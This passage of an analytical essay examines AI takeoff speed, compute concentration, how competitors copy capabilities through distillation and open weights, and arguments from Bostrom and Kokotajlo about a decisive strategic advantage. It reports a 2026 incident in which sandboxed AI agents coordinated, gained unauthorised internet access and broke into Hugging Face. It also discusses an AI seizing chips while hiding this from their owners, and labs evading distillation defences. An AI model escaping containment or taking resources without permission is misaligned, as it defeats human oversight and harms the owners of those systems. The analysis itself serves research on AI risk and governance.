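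Newer evidence makes the 9 percent figure look dated. Anthropic's staff now put their productivity gain at about twelvefold. Over 16 points, that would be almost 16 percent a point, just above the threshold. But the company's best internal model presumably scores higher than Opus 4.8, so the gain should be spread over more points. And when experiments are scarce, research effort rises less than employees' productivity does. Cotra's calculation implies that methods were improving two to three times as fast, and even a threefold increase would be at most 7 percent a point. The loop therefore still seems too weak to sustain itself, though nobody can measure well by how much.

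Crossing the threshold might also produce only a temporary burst. Cunningham and colleagues consider AI that can improve one part of the training process but not another. If each part uses half the compute, nearly eliminating the compute one part needs only doubles overall efficiency, and the other part then limits further gains. Such bursts seem likely, since AI is much better at work with quick, clear tests.

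### Hardware that already exists

The hardware limit discussed so far is the wait for new chips, but Yudkowsky's case for a fast takeoff also relied on existing hardware. If people have built many computers and use them inefficiently, an AI with better methods can improve without a new chip factory, as quickly as it can get access to those computers and change what they run.

The argument is stronger now in one respect, because far more suitable hardware exists. If expert-level AI researchers cost as much to run as today's models, existing chips could run millions of them. A laboratory that uses a fifth of its compute for research could also increase that amount fivefold without buying chips, by taking the rest from customers, although it would lose the income from serving them. If a new method cuts the compute needed for each experiment to a tenth, the same chips can run ten times as many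 experiments.

Whitfill and Wu raise a problem with the last of these. Better algorithms make the main training run and the experiments more efficient by the same factor. The laboratory can train a better model, but if it then needs experiments at that new level, it can run no more of them than before. Unused hardware therefore helps more with a shortage of AI workers than with a shortage of frontier experiments. Moving chips away from customers helps with both shortages, but a laboratory can do that only once.

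Yudkowsky's idea of an AI seizing other people's computers has become less far-fetched. Chan and colleagues describe a 2026 incident in which about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, supposedly isolated from each other during security tests, coordinated their work, gained unauthorised internet access and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. However, the agents were after private information rather than chips. To speed up frontier research with stolen hardware, an AI would need many of the specialised chips in large data centres, and it would have to keep the owners from noticing or switching the chips off.

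Existing hardware therefore weakens the claim that further gains must wait for factories to make more chips, but it mainly helps whoever already controls a lot of it. A small project with a much better method would still have to rent, buy or steal chips, while a large laboratory could start using the method the same week.

### Who owns the compute

A hardware limit slows the leader and its rivals alike, so it leaves any advantage in compute intact. Widely available AI programming tools can even increase the effect of this advantage on research output. When people do the research, a laboratory with ten times the compute but the same number of researchers gets only about 3.2 times the output at an elasticity of 1. When AI does the research, the researchers also run on chips, so a laboratory with ten times the compute can run ten times as many AI researchers and experiments, producing ten times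 the output at any elasticity in the table above. Duplicated work would reduce the advantage somewhat. But once every competitor has a good AI researcher, a laboratory can no longer make up for a shortage of chips with talent as it used to.

The same reasoning makes a takeoff by a small team less likely. Hanson's UberTool could not run enough experiments to outpace the large laboratories unless its methods needed far less compute than theirs. A hardware limit would therefore protect well against a takeoff by an unknown newcomer, but very little against one by a laboratory that already owns a large share of the world's AI chips.

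Compute has been moving into AI companies. Ho and Whitfill report that private firms own a growing share of AI chip clusters, that universities produce a shrinking share of notable models, and that OpenAI more than doubled its compute in a year. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $1 billion on research compute and $700 million on salaries, so hardware was already the larger cost of competing. Wildeford loosely estimates that an AI company has 10,000 times as much compute for internal use as an outside user has.

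These figures show a wide gap between laboratories and everyone else. Whether one leading laboratory could get far ahead of the others depends on the gaps among them, which the figures don't cover.

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity is growing by a factor of about 3.3 a year, which means it doubles every seven months. At that rate, a competitor with a tenth of the leader's compute would reach the leader's present amount in a little under two years. If both kept the same share of the total, the leader would still have ten times as much as the competitor.

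Those shares can shift in the leader's favour even when the total can't grow any faster. A better model brings in more revenue and investment, which can pay for chips that would otherwise have gone to a rival. New data centres are also becoming harder to build. Local opposition stopped at least 20 projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026, according to *The Economist* figures cited by Cunningham and colleagues. A shortage of data centres does the most harm to competitors who haven't built theirs yet.

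## How quickly competitors get the same capabilities

A competitor can benefit from a stronger AI system without learning how to build one. It may be able to use the system, train on its outputs or run a copy of its parameters. It may also be able to learn the methods behind the system. Access, outputs, parameters and methods spread at different speeds, and a competitor that has one may lack the others.

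| Channel | What the competitor gets | What it still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Paid access | Use of the tool, and its outputs | Parameters, training methods, any guarantee of future access |
| Publication | The know-how that the developer chose to describe | The trained model, and compute to train one |
| Distillation | Outputs on which to train its own model | The methods that produced the stronger model |
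| Open weights | Parameters to run, study and retrain | Usually the training data and code |
| Staff moves | Know-how, including what failed | Parameters and compute |
| Theft | Parameters, code or plans, even for unreleased models | Compute, and people who know the stolen system well |
| Independent discovery | Know-how that its own staff understand | The months or years the search took |

Paid access is the quickest way for competitors to get the same capabilities. Once a laboratory starts selling a model, engineers at rival companies can use it to write training code the same day. OpenAI's contract generally forbids customers from using its outputs to develop competing models, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*, but such rules are hard to enforce. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026)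 reports Anthropic's claim that the Chinese company Alibaba used Claude to build its internal training infrastructure and research model design. If that is right, the leader's product sped up a follower's own research, which helps the follower even if it copies nothing.

Publication gives everyone the same know-how at once, but developers rarely describe their failed experiments. Researchers who change jobs can take that knowledge with them. Nobody seems to have measured how fast capabilities spread through hiring. According to thezvi, METR received data attributing progress to specific employees when it assessed Anthropic, but Anthropic redacted the details. If a few people account for most discoveries, a rival could gain a lot by hiring one of them. Hiring should spread less know-how as AI takes over more of the research, because employees will know less of it themselves. Changing jobs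 also takes months, which is slow compared with a very fast takeoff.

A thief can steal a model that isn't for sale. The stolen parameters don't show how the developer trained the model, and the thief needs a lot of chips to run many copies. But if the model can do AI research, the thief can also use it to help develop the next model. The same is true of anyone who downloads a strong open-weight model.

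Competitors can discover the same capabilities independently, without a leak. Laboratories with similar designs and tools tend to explore the same ideas, and once they hear that something works, they know where to look.

### Copying through distillation

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes distillation as a normal technique that laboratories use to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. A competitor can do the same with somebody else's model if it can collect enough of that model's answers to train its own. The reasoning that a model writes before it answers is especially valuable, because the competitor's model can learn the intermediate steps as well as the result, so developers try to hide that reasoning.

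In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By October it was accusing seven, and Infobae reports figures for several of them.

| Laboratory | Exchanges that Anthropic attributes to it | Period in 2026 | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | Added a fixed instruction that made Claude write out its reasoning |
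| Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | May to July | Evaded protections on reasoning by replaying material between sessions, and secretly forwarded its own customers' requests |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | Forwarded its own users' requests |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | June and July | Rotated accounts to extract reasoning, then cleaned it for training |

These four totals add up to about twelve times the February figure, though Anthropic may also have become better at detecting the campaigns. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the matter, and outsiders can't check its numbers.

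Distillation can start soon after a release. Claude Opus 4.7, one of the models Alibaba allegedly copied, came out in mid-April, and Anthropic's count for Alibaba starts in May. It is much harder to say how far distillation closes the gap. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither the US government's accusations nor Anthropic's figures measure how important distillation is to Chinese AI as a whole. The accused companies may have reached similar scores largely through their own work.

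A leader can also make distillation harder. CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial* reports that, according to Anthropic, a new classifier cut the extraction of Claude's reasoning by a factor of 10 to 100. Anthropic also stopped new accounts from editing the earlier text of a conversation and began to charge for some blocked requests. Zhipu first tried to copy the cyber skills of Claude Fable 5, then switched to an older Claude model and another laboratory's model when the defences made its results worse. Anthropic expects copiers to keep adapting and expects to keep updating its defences indefinitely. It says it has not yet faced a very sophisticated and persistent attempt to get around the new ones.

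One laboratory's defences don't stop distillation if a rival sells a similar model. After Anthropic tightened its controls, DeepSeek and Moonshot reportedly turned to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. IBTimes UK stresses that this report relies on anonymous sources and that nobody has published technical evidence for it. OpenAI separately said in September that it had disrupted a campaign involving more than 15,000 users, and it linked the core of the campaign to people connected with Moonshot. Moonshot has previously denied building its models by distillation.

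A leader that is only slightly ahead therefore has limited control over distillation. If it were far ahead, competitors would have no comparable model to distil instead, and its own defences would matter much more.

Distillation can also spread capabilities through open-weight models. Anthropic claims that Zhipu copied cyber skills from American models while developing GLM-5.3, which is open-weight. Skills that one company copied through hidden accounts may then reach anyone who downloads the model.

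### How far behind open-weight models are

To measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private, researchers take a new open-weight model's score on a test and find out when a closed model first reached it. The measured lag depends on the test.

In May 2026, Epoch AI found that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its Capabilities Index. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, it had put the lag at three months and the gap at about 7 points.

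Individual models can differ a lot from the average. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 the previous November, so Kimi was at least five months behind. Epoch's uncertainty range for Kimi is 148 to 159, which is wide enough to change the estimated lag by months.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two types of test that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used to measure models' cyber skills in July 2026. In the first, models got five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. In the second, they had to attack simulated networks from start to finish. One network has about 20 machines and requires a 32-step attack, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

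Z.ai's GLM-5.2 performed about as well on the narrow tasks as closed models released four months earlier, but on the long attack it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the narrow tasks. On the long attack it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best models at cyber tasks even when it was new.

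yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, used another combined score, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists two further results, one from a cyber version of its index and one from a test in which models interpret photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

| Test | Date | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| General index, Epoch AI | October 2025 | 3 months |
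| General index, Epoch AI | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Artificial Analysis index, yaroslavvb | June 2026 | 3.4 months, for GLM-5.2 |
| Cyber tests, AISI | Most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Cyber tests, AISI | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Furniture assembly, Epoch AI | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Cyber index, Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The lag of open-weight models shows no clear trend, since the general lag grew slightly while the cyber lag measured by AISI shrank. AISI warns that its result can't be used to predict how soon open-weight models will match the unusually large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. According to the newsletter Interconnects, the gap on Epoch's general index has been roughly 3 to 7 months since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025.

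A capability is often cheaper to use by the time competitors get it. AISI estimates that a full-length attempt at a simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A firm that can wait half a year may therefore be able to run many more copies for the same money.

### How long a leading model stays ahead

Most developers of open-weight models have much less compute than the largest American laboratories, so whether one system could pull away depends more on the lag among those laboratories. Release dates and scores in Epoch AI's data give a rough estimate of that lag. GPT-5 put OpenAI in first place in August 2025. Google took the lead 103 days later with Gemini 3 Pro, and OpenAI took it back 23 days after that with GPT-5.2. Google led again after another 70 days, but OpenAI regained the lead 14 days later with GPT-5.4 Pro.

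The margins were mostly smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. For example, GPT-5.2 overtook Gemini 3 Pro by 0.3 points, while the uncertainty range for each model spans about 10. So the companies were probably level during these months, rather than repeatedly overtaking each other. Meta was slightly behind, with its Muse Spark scoring 155.1 in April 2026, two months after OpenAI and Anthropic had reached that level.

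These companies had strong AI programming tools and a lot of compute, and none of them got far ahead with a released model. That is decent evidence that capabilities spread quickly at the pace of progress in 2025 and early 2026. But release dates don't show when the companies first had their models.

### What it costs to match an existing capability

A competitor with less compute can still catch up if the compute needed to reach a given capability level falls quickly. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's technical governance team, estimates that it falls by a factor of 16 to 60 a year. The paper fits a line through models from 2023 to 2025 that were unusually capable for their training compute. A well-known earlier estimate, based mostly on data from before 2023 and only on the main training run, was a factor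 of about 3 a year.

Suppose a follower has 1/k of the training compute that the leader used, and the compute needed falls by a factor of g a year. The follower has to wait

time to catch up = ln(k) / ln(g) years

A competitor with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 months to get the same capabilities if g is 3, 10 months if g is 16, and 7 months if g is 60. If its compute also grows 3.3-fold a year, the worldwide rate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, those times fall to about 12, 7 and 5 months. MIRI's range is then close to the lags that Epoch and AISI measured. This is only weak confirmation, since both sets of figures are probably based on many of the same open-weight models.

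Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after OpenAI's GPT-5 and scored only 1.8 points lower, apparently with about an eleventh of the training compute. Epoch AI estimates that training took about 5.8 × 10^24 arithmetic operations for Kimi K2.5 and roughly 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5, though it calls the GPT-5 figure speculative.

MIRI's estimate may be too high. Newer developers may train more specifically for the benchmarks, and test questions may have leaked into newer training data. Many recent models also reason at length before answering, which moves some of the computation from training to use. Some of that is real progress, but if a model takes little computation to train and a lot to run, the training figures alone overstate the savings.

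Catching up is also easier than leading. The follower knows the target is reachable, can read whatever the leader has published, and may be able to distil the leader's model. The leader can't use these shortcuts to find the next improvement, so a 60-fold yearly saving for followers doesn't mean the leader's own methods improve 60-fold a year.

### Why the real lag may be longer

Developers can train for public benchmarks, and followers may do so more than leaders. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers haven't seen, and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If so, a measured lag of four months may really be seven or eight. Private tests may also overstate the gap, because the people who run them often use Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which may run them badly. Interconnects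 points out that CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, uses a different mix of tests from Epoch's, including a private one, and that this choice strongly affects the measured gap.

Task length matters too, because AI research involves long projects. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both did relatively worse on AISI's long attacks than on its narrow tasks. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has fewer long tests. It also can't tell whether the models got stuck because they lacked cyber skill or because they couldn't sustain a long plan. Interconnects criticises the usual benchmarks for running every model in a simple scaffold, even though developers train their models to work in much better ones.

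AISI and yaroslavvb also measure the lag on the day an open-weight model comes out, when it is shortest. If the next one comes out three months later, users of open-weight models are by then three months further behind. An open-weight model that matches an older competing model can also be far behind the current best. When yaroslavvb took the measurements in June 2026, GLM-5.2 scored 51, the same as GPT-5.4, but Claude Fable 5 already scored 60.

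All of these comparisons leave out models that nobody outside the company can test.

### What the laboratories keep back

METR's assessment of Anthropic covered three unreleased models, labelled Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4 in its report. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July 2026, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. When METR published its findings on 5 November, Model 2 had been complete for at least three months and still wasn't on sale.

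Comparing release dates can hide part of Anthropic's lead. Suppose a rival releases a model that matches one Anthropic released four months earlier. If Anthropic had used its model for three months before releasing it, and the rival released its own as soon as it was ready, the real lag is seven months. If both companies wait equally long, the gap between release dates equals the real lag. Other leading laboratories probably have unreleased models too, but METR hasn't published a comparable assessment of any of them.

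Anthropic's public models are good tools in wide use, so its unreleased models don't contradict the availability premise. But the unreleased models show that the best tool can go months without being widely available. The staff who told METR that AI had made them about twelve times as productive were using a model that their competitors couldn't buy.

Know-how is even harder to get. Anthropic co-founder McCandlish said the company redacted the causes of its speed-up partly for commercial reasons and partly because publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat. METR's researchers had unusual access and agreed to the redactions in advance, yet the company still refused a few of their requests and excluded especially sensitive topics from the interviews. Anthropic evidently believes that its rivals don't already know everything in the full report.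 It could be overestimating how useful the details would be, since other laboratories may have discovered some of them independently.

A company can also sell a model while withholding one of its abilities. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that OpenAI would give GPT-6 Astra's full cyber capabilities only to a small group of testers. This restriction has little effect on a firm that wants help with ordinary software, but it matters more to a firm that has to protect its own models from theft, which involves finding security flaws.

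OpenAI's dispute over Cursor suggests that a leader may be willing to cut off a popular programming tool altogether. Cursor gives programmers access to models from several companies. In August 2026 SpaceX, which also owns the AI developer xAI, completed its purchase of Cursor. On 28 August, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it would end Cursor's access to its models on 12 November, saying it couldn't trust SpaceX to keep to OpenAI's terms.

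The cut-off never happened. OpenAI extended access on 12 November without setting a new deadline, as Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports, and announced a new agreement with SpaceX on 2 December. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* reports that Cursor, now called Grok Build, will offer the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. The agreement includes stronger protections governing how customers may use the models and their outputs, but neither company has described them in detail.

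OpenAI hasn't explained the change. Clubic repeats two guesses from TechCrunch: that OpenAI wanted more revenue before going public, and that SpaceX hoped to gain OpenAI as a data-centre customer. Anthropic reportedly already pays SpaceX 1.25 billion dollars a month for computing. If the guesses are right, they illustrate Hanson's point about interdependence. Companies that compete in AI also buy from each other, which makes it expensive to shut a rival out.

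But the agreement covers only models that OpenAI has decided to sell. Commercial pressure can keep those models available without giving SpaceX or anyone else the model OpenAI's researchers are using to build the next one.

### Self-improvement work in China

Chinese developers are also trying to automate AI research. In March 2026, Luo Fuli, who leads the development of Xiaomi's MiMo model, predicted that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend in AI over the following year (Chow, 2026, *China races against US for AI’s holy grail*). In September, researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and other institutions published a five-stage plan for recursive self-improvement.

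CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* describes a first stage in which AI only carries out improvement procedures that people have designed. It then begins to choose how to upgrade itself, and later decides what new information or experience it needs. In the last stage, it keeps refining the methods for improving AI. The plan gives no dates, but the researchers see a fairly clear path in software engineering and greater obstacles in robotics and scientific discovery.

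Some Chinese companies have gone beyond plans. MiniMax's researchers say that their 2.7 model could update its memory and build complex skills while it ran training experiments, and that the results fed back into its learning. DeepSeek has developed its own scaffold for long tasks. Z.ai intends to spend about 60 percent of the net proceeds from a 5-billion-dollar fundraising round on its next models and a "fully self-training system". None of this shows how much faster the companies now improve their models, and there is no Chinese equivalent of METR's assessment. It does show that Chinese companies are also pursuing the idea of using AI to build better AI.

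Compute is the larger obstacle. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told CNA that American companies still seem several months ahead and have more compute to run models. He thinks Chinese researchers are very good at getting results from scarce hardware, but that the shortage still holds them back. A Chinese laboratory could therefore learn exactly how an American one automates its research, but have enough chips to run only a fraction as many automated researchers.

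### Which tools competitors actually have

Most software firms can now buy strong programming help and combine it with a good scaffold. Open-weight models do a growing share of the same work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could handle many of the coding tasks that had made Anthropic's business so large. The premise that AI programming tools are widely available is therefore true for tools of this quality.

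Firms usually have to wait to get the parameters of a model as good as today's best public one. The measured delay is about four months on general benchmarks and up to seven on harder or more specialised tests, and it may be considerably longer for research projects that take days or weeks. Training methods spread less predictably. A rival may read about one next month, discover it independently next year or never learn that it exists.

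A leading laboratory keeps some things entirely to itself while they still give it an advantage. These include its strongest internal model, the records of its failed experiments and the methods it thinks would speed up its rivals. It eventually sells older versions of its models, but by then it has normally trained something better.

The measured lags also come from years in which the leaders sold their best models, or something close to them, within months. Competitors could use those models, copy their outputs and aim to match them. If a leader stopped selling, competitors would lose paid access and distillation, and would have to rely on employees changing companies, theft and their own discoveries. Nobody has measured how fast a capability spreads in those ways alone. A leader in a fast takeoff might find it easier to stop selling than OpenAI did with Cursor, if its investors were willing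 to fund it for a few months without that income.

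## When a head start in months becomes a large lead in capability

The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months on general tests. At the pace of recent years, a developer four months behind can still have a competitive product. The same lag would matter much more if the leader were making what is now a year's progress every few weeks.

### The same lag at different speeds

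Suppose capability grows tenfold a year and a follower always reaches the leader's present level four months later. The lead is then whatever the leader gains in four months:

capability lead = (growth factor per year)^(lag in years) = 10^(1/3) ≈ 2.2

At double the pace, capability grows a hundredfold a year, because two tenfold steps fit into the same time.

| Pace of progress | Growth in a year | Lead with a four-month lag | Lag that would keep the lead at 2.2 times |
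|---|---|---|---|
| Starting pace | 10 times | 2.2 times | 4 months |
| Double | 100 times | 4.6 times | 2 months |
| Ten times | 10 billion times | About 2,150 times | 12 days |

These figures are an illustration, not a forecast. "Capability" here means effective compute, the amount of computing that a developer using a fixed older method would need to build an equally good system. A 2,150-fold lead in effective compute doesn't make the leader 2,150 times as clever, or make a factory or a drug trial run 2,150 times as fast. Ord makes a similar point about recent models of an intelligence explosion. Many of them track how efficiently AI uses compute, so they describe rapid growth in the amount of AI labour but leave out growth in intelligence.

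The largest lead in the table is four months at ten times the old pace, which equals 40 months of progress at the old pace. In late 2026, a developer that far behind would be competing using a model from the summer of 2023, when GPT-4 was the best available.

Each doubling of the pace squares the lead in capability, from 2.2 to 4.6, then to about 21 and about 460. So if AI keeps speeding up its own development, this lead keeps growing even though the follower never falls further behind in months. Ord lists this among the dangers of recursive self-improvement, because it makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

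Researchers take the possibility of a tenfold pace seriously. Chan and colleagues calculate that if the returns to research stayed at their estimated historical levels, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of AI taking over all AI research. A year's worth of progress would then take about five weeks. This assumes that no other bottleneck appears, but a shortage of compute for experiments could easily be one.

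The same arithmetic applies to any plan with a fixed schedule. In a paper on AI and international security, OpenAI imagines that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast. Before the last of twelve planned American submarines was first deployed, the science would be fifty years beyond the level people had expected it to reach by the end of that submarine's service.

### Adding copying

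A constant lag is a hidden assumption about how fast followers copy. To make it explicit, let x be the natural logarithm of the lead, so that x = 0 means the two are level. The leader's own research raises its capability faster than the follower's research does, by d a year. Copying closes the gap at a rate c:

dx/dt = d − c × x

This is the earlier equation for a leader and a follower, with logarithms in place of doublings, and it settles in the same way:

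x = d / c, so the lead settles at e^(d/c)

If the leader's extra growth rate, d, is 1 a year, then without copying its lead would multiply by 2.7 every year. If the copying rate, c, is 2 a year and the leader's extra growth stopped, copying would halve x in about four months. In the table, the two start with equal capability.

| Extra growth d, copying c | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 1 year | Settles at |
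|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d = 1, c = 2 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.65 times |
| d = 10, c = 2 | 2.2 | 7.2 | 24 | 75 | 148 times |
| d = 10, c = 20 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.65 times |

If the leader's extra growth rises tenfold and copying stays at the same speed, the lead settles at 148 times instead of 1.65. Doubling the speed of copying would reduce that to about 12 times. The lead returns to 1.65 times only if copying speeds up by the same factor as the leader's extra growth, in this case tenfold.

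The lead also takes time to build. With d = 10 and c = 2, a three-month burst of progress puts the leader ahead by a factor of about 7. If the leader's extra growth then stops, copying reduces the lead to a factor of 2.7 over the next four months.

The lag can look harmless even as the lead in capability grows. Suppose the leader's capability grows tenfold every year when d is 1 and tenfold every 1.2 months when d is 10. With c = 2, the follower is eventually 2.6 months behind in both cases, but the leader is 1.65 times as capable as the follower in the first case and 148 times as capable in the second. The equation gives a constant lag when everything speeds up except copying.

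For the same reason, we can't infer the speed of copying from the measured lags. At tenfold yearly growth, a follower that does no research of its own and copies at c = 3 would lag by four months. So would a follower whose own research runs at 80 percent of the leader's pace and that copies at c = 0.6. Nobody has yet observed what happens to copying when progress becomes ten times as fast.

AI can speed up some of the ways a rival catches up. With good programming tools, a rival can rebuild a published method in days, and collect and clean a stronger model's outputs faster than people could. But hiring somebody away from the leader still takes months, and training a new model takes about three months. At ten times the starting pace, a leader gains more than 300-fold in those three months. The leader has to train models too, so its progress would come in large steps unless developers found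 ways to shorten training runs.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom points out in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that competitors need time and effort to use even a freely published idea. Its originator therefore has an effective monopoly for a short period, which in a fast takeoff may be long enough to gain a large lead in capability.

### What shared tools equalise

The effect of AI programming tools on d depends on who has them. Suppose that without such tools, the leader's research raises its capability at a rate of 2.5 a year, and the follower's at 2. A new tool makes research four times as fast, while copying stays at c = 2.

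| Situation | Leader's rate | Follower's own rate | d | Lead settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has the tool | 2.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.3 times |
| Only the leader has it | 10 | 2 | 8 | 55 times |
| Both have it | 10 | 8 | 2 | 2.7 times |
| Follower's version speeds research up only 3.5 times | 10 | 7 | 3 | 4.5 times |
| Both have it, and the leader gets 50 percent more compute | 15 | 8 | 7 | 33 times |

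(The last line assumes that research speeds up in proportion to compute, as it might once AI does all the research.)

Sharing the tool cuts d from 8 to 2, and even a slightly weaker version gives the follower most of the benefit. This is the strongest case for the diffusion argument. But d doesn't fall back to 0.5, because the tool also multiplies the leader's remaining advantages. Copying would have to become four times as fast to bring the lead back to 1.3 times.

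Extra compute can undo much of the limit that shared programming tools place on one system's lead. Shared tools equalize one of the resources that Hanson listed in his debate with Yudkowsky, but they increase the effect of inequality in the others.

Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion about openness. If all developers have the same algorithms, or even the same source code, the remaining differences in performance come mainly from computation and data. He expects that more developers would then have nearly the best AI, and that one of them would be less likely to be able to keep the benefits to itself. Published methods help followers more than a shared programming tool does, because they give the leader and followers the same discovery, while a tool only helps each of them search.

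In 2017 Bostrom thought a single corporation was more likely to make a crucial discovery about algorithms than to control most of the world's computing power. If so, sharing algorithms would remove the more likely source of a large lead. Since then a few companies have accumulated enormous amounts of computing power, so the inequality in computing power that would remain after sharing algorithms is now a bigger problem.

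He also describes a case in which openness helps a small group win. If developers keep everything secret, each has to make every necessary discovery itself, which strongly favours large groups. If they share everything, they are all one insight short at the same time, and a group's chance of finding that insight is roughly proportional to its size. A small group that finds it could suddenly take the lead if plenty of hardware is available to make use of it. In the equation, d stays close to zero until the last discovery and then jumps. Whether the group stays ahead depends on how well it keeps the insight secret and whether it has the hardware.

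### Bostrom: takeoff speed and the distance between projects

The idea of a decisive advantage comes from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which sets the threshold at "complete world domination" (quoted in *Counter considerations on AI arms races*). Bostrom compares how long a takeoff lasts with how far apart the leading projects are. A project with a two-month lead finishes a week-long takeoff before its nearest rival has started, whereas several projects will probably go through a twenty-year takeoff together.

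*Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book, explains the stages he expects. After a machine passes human level, it reaches a "crossover", the point at which it does most of the work of improving itself. Later it becomes as capable as all of human civilisation, and eventually far more capable.

A lag of months can become a large lead at the crossover. Suppose the leader's progress becomes ten times as fast on the day it crosses over, and a rival crosses over four months later. By then the leader is 2,150 times ahead. From then on, both improve equally fast, so the lead stays at that level.

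*Superintelligence* (2020), a blog's summary of the relevant chapter of Bostrom's book of the same name, reports that he thinks a lead of months could be enough for a decisive advantage. He also expects exponential growth after the crossover, which by this account makes it more likely that the leading project gains such an advantage "even if the takeoff is not fast". *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, however, describes a very rapid takeoff as his main argument for a decisive advantage. The two readings are compatible, since a year-long takeoff would be moderate by Bostrom's standards, but a four-month lag would still be a third of it.

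Bostrom's argument depends on an increase in pace that rivals can't share until they reach the crossover themselves. Copying must also be too slow to bring them there much sooner. KatjaGrace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, an online discussion of the chapter, points out that before the crossover most of a system's improvement comes from the rest of the world, which must then be improving about as fast. So the leader should reach the crossover with only a small lead, and its rivals should be close to their own.

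Widely available programming tools strengthen that point, because they bring everyone closer to the crossover at the same time. At ten times the starting pace, a rival that arrives 12 days later faces a lead of only 2.2 times. But even with these tools, a gap of months could remain if the last step before the crossover depends on an unreleased model or a very large experiment.

In the same discussion, Christiano agrees with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability would give somebody a decisive advantage, especially if they surprised most of the world. Without such changes, he sees little reason to treat AI as exceptional. He adds that a large lead could also arise if the capacity to do AI research suddenly proved far more valuable than anyone thought. A company with 0.01 percent of the world's resources might then hold 90 percent of them at the new prices. Christiano considers this unlikely.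 It looks even less likely now that investors compete to fund AI research, because they would have to be missing most of its value.

### Kokotajlo: thirty years in a few months

Kokotajlo tried in 2019 to show that a decisive advantage doesn't require a sudden takeoff. He accepted Christiano's prediction that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times as fast, and asked how long a lead had been enough to be decisive during the Industrial Revolution itself.

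Kokotajlo compares armies from different periods using Elo ratings, which rank chess players. A player rated 400 points above an opponent wins about 90 percent of the time. Kokotajlo thinks Germany in 1939 would have been about 400 points stronger than the whole world was in 1910. The best warships of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and a fighter plane could shoot down planes thirty years older until it ran out of ammunition. He concludes that a nation thirty years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world. If progress is 10 times as fast, the necessary lead is 3 years, and if it is 100 times as fast, 0.3 years.

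Leads of that length are common in technology, and Kokotajlo gives two reasons to think a project could keep one during a takeoff. Leaks and spying depend on people and institutions, so he doesn't expect them to become 10 to 100 times as frequent. Soviet spies worked inside the Manhattan Project, yet the Soviet Union needed another four years to build its first bomb. He also doubts that projects would come under much more pressure to sell what they had. DeepMind, for example, was losing its parent company something like a billion dollars a year when he wrote.

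In his scenario, the leading companies "go quiet" as progress begins to speed up. They keep using public research but publish none of their own. The leader starts a year ahead, but leaks and spying cut this to six months. He equates those six months with a lead of 15 to 150 years in the Industrial Revolution. He seems to have miscalculated, since half a year at 10 to 100 times the pace equals 5 to 50 years. By his own thirty-year standard, six months would be enough only if progress were at least 60 times as fast.

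The historical comparison has a further weakness. A Germany transported from 1939 to 1910 would bring its factories, army and millions of trained people. An AI company ahead of the world in software would have none of these, so thirty years of progress in AI may give it much less power than a thirty-year lead across a whole economy would.

### His correction, and what remains of the case

A few months after publishing the argument, Kokotajlo found a more basic mistake in it. He explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time.

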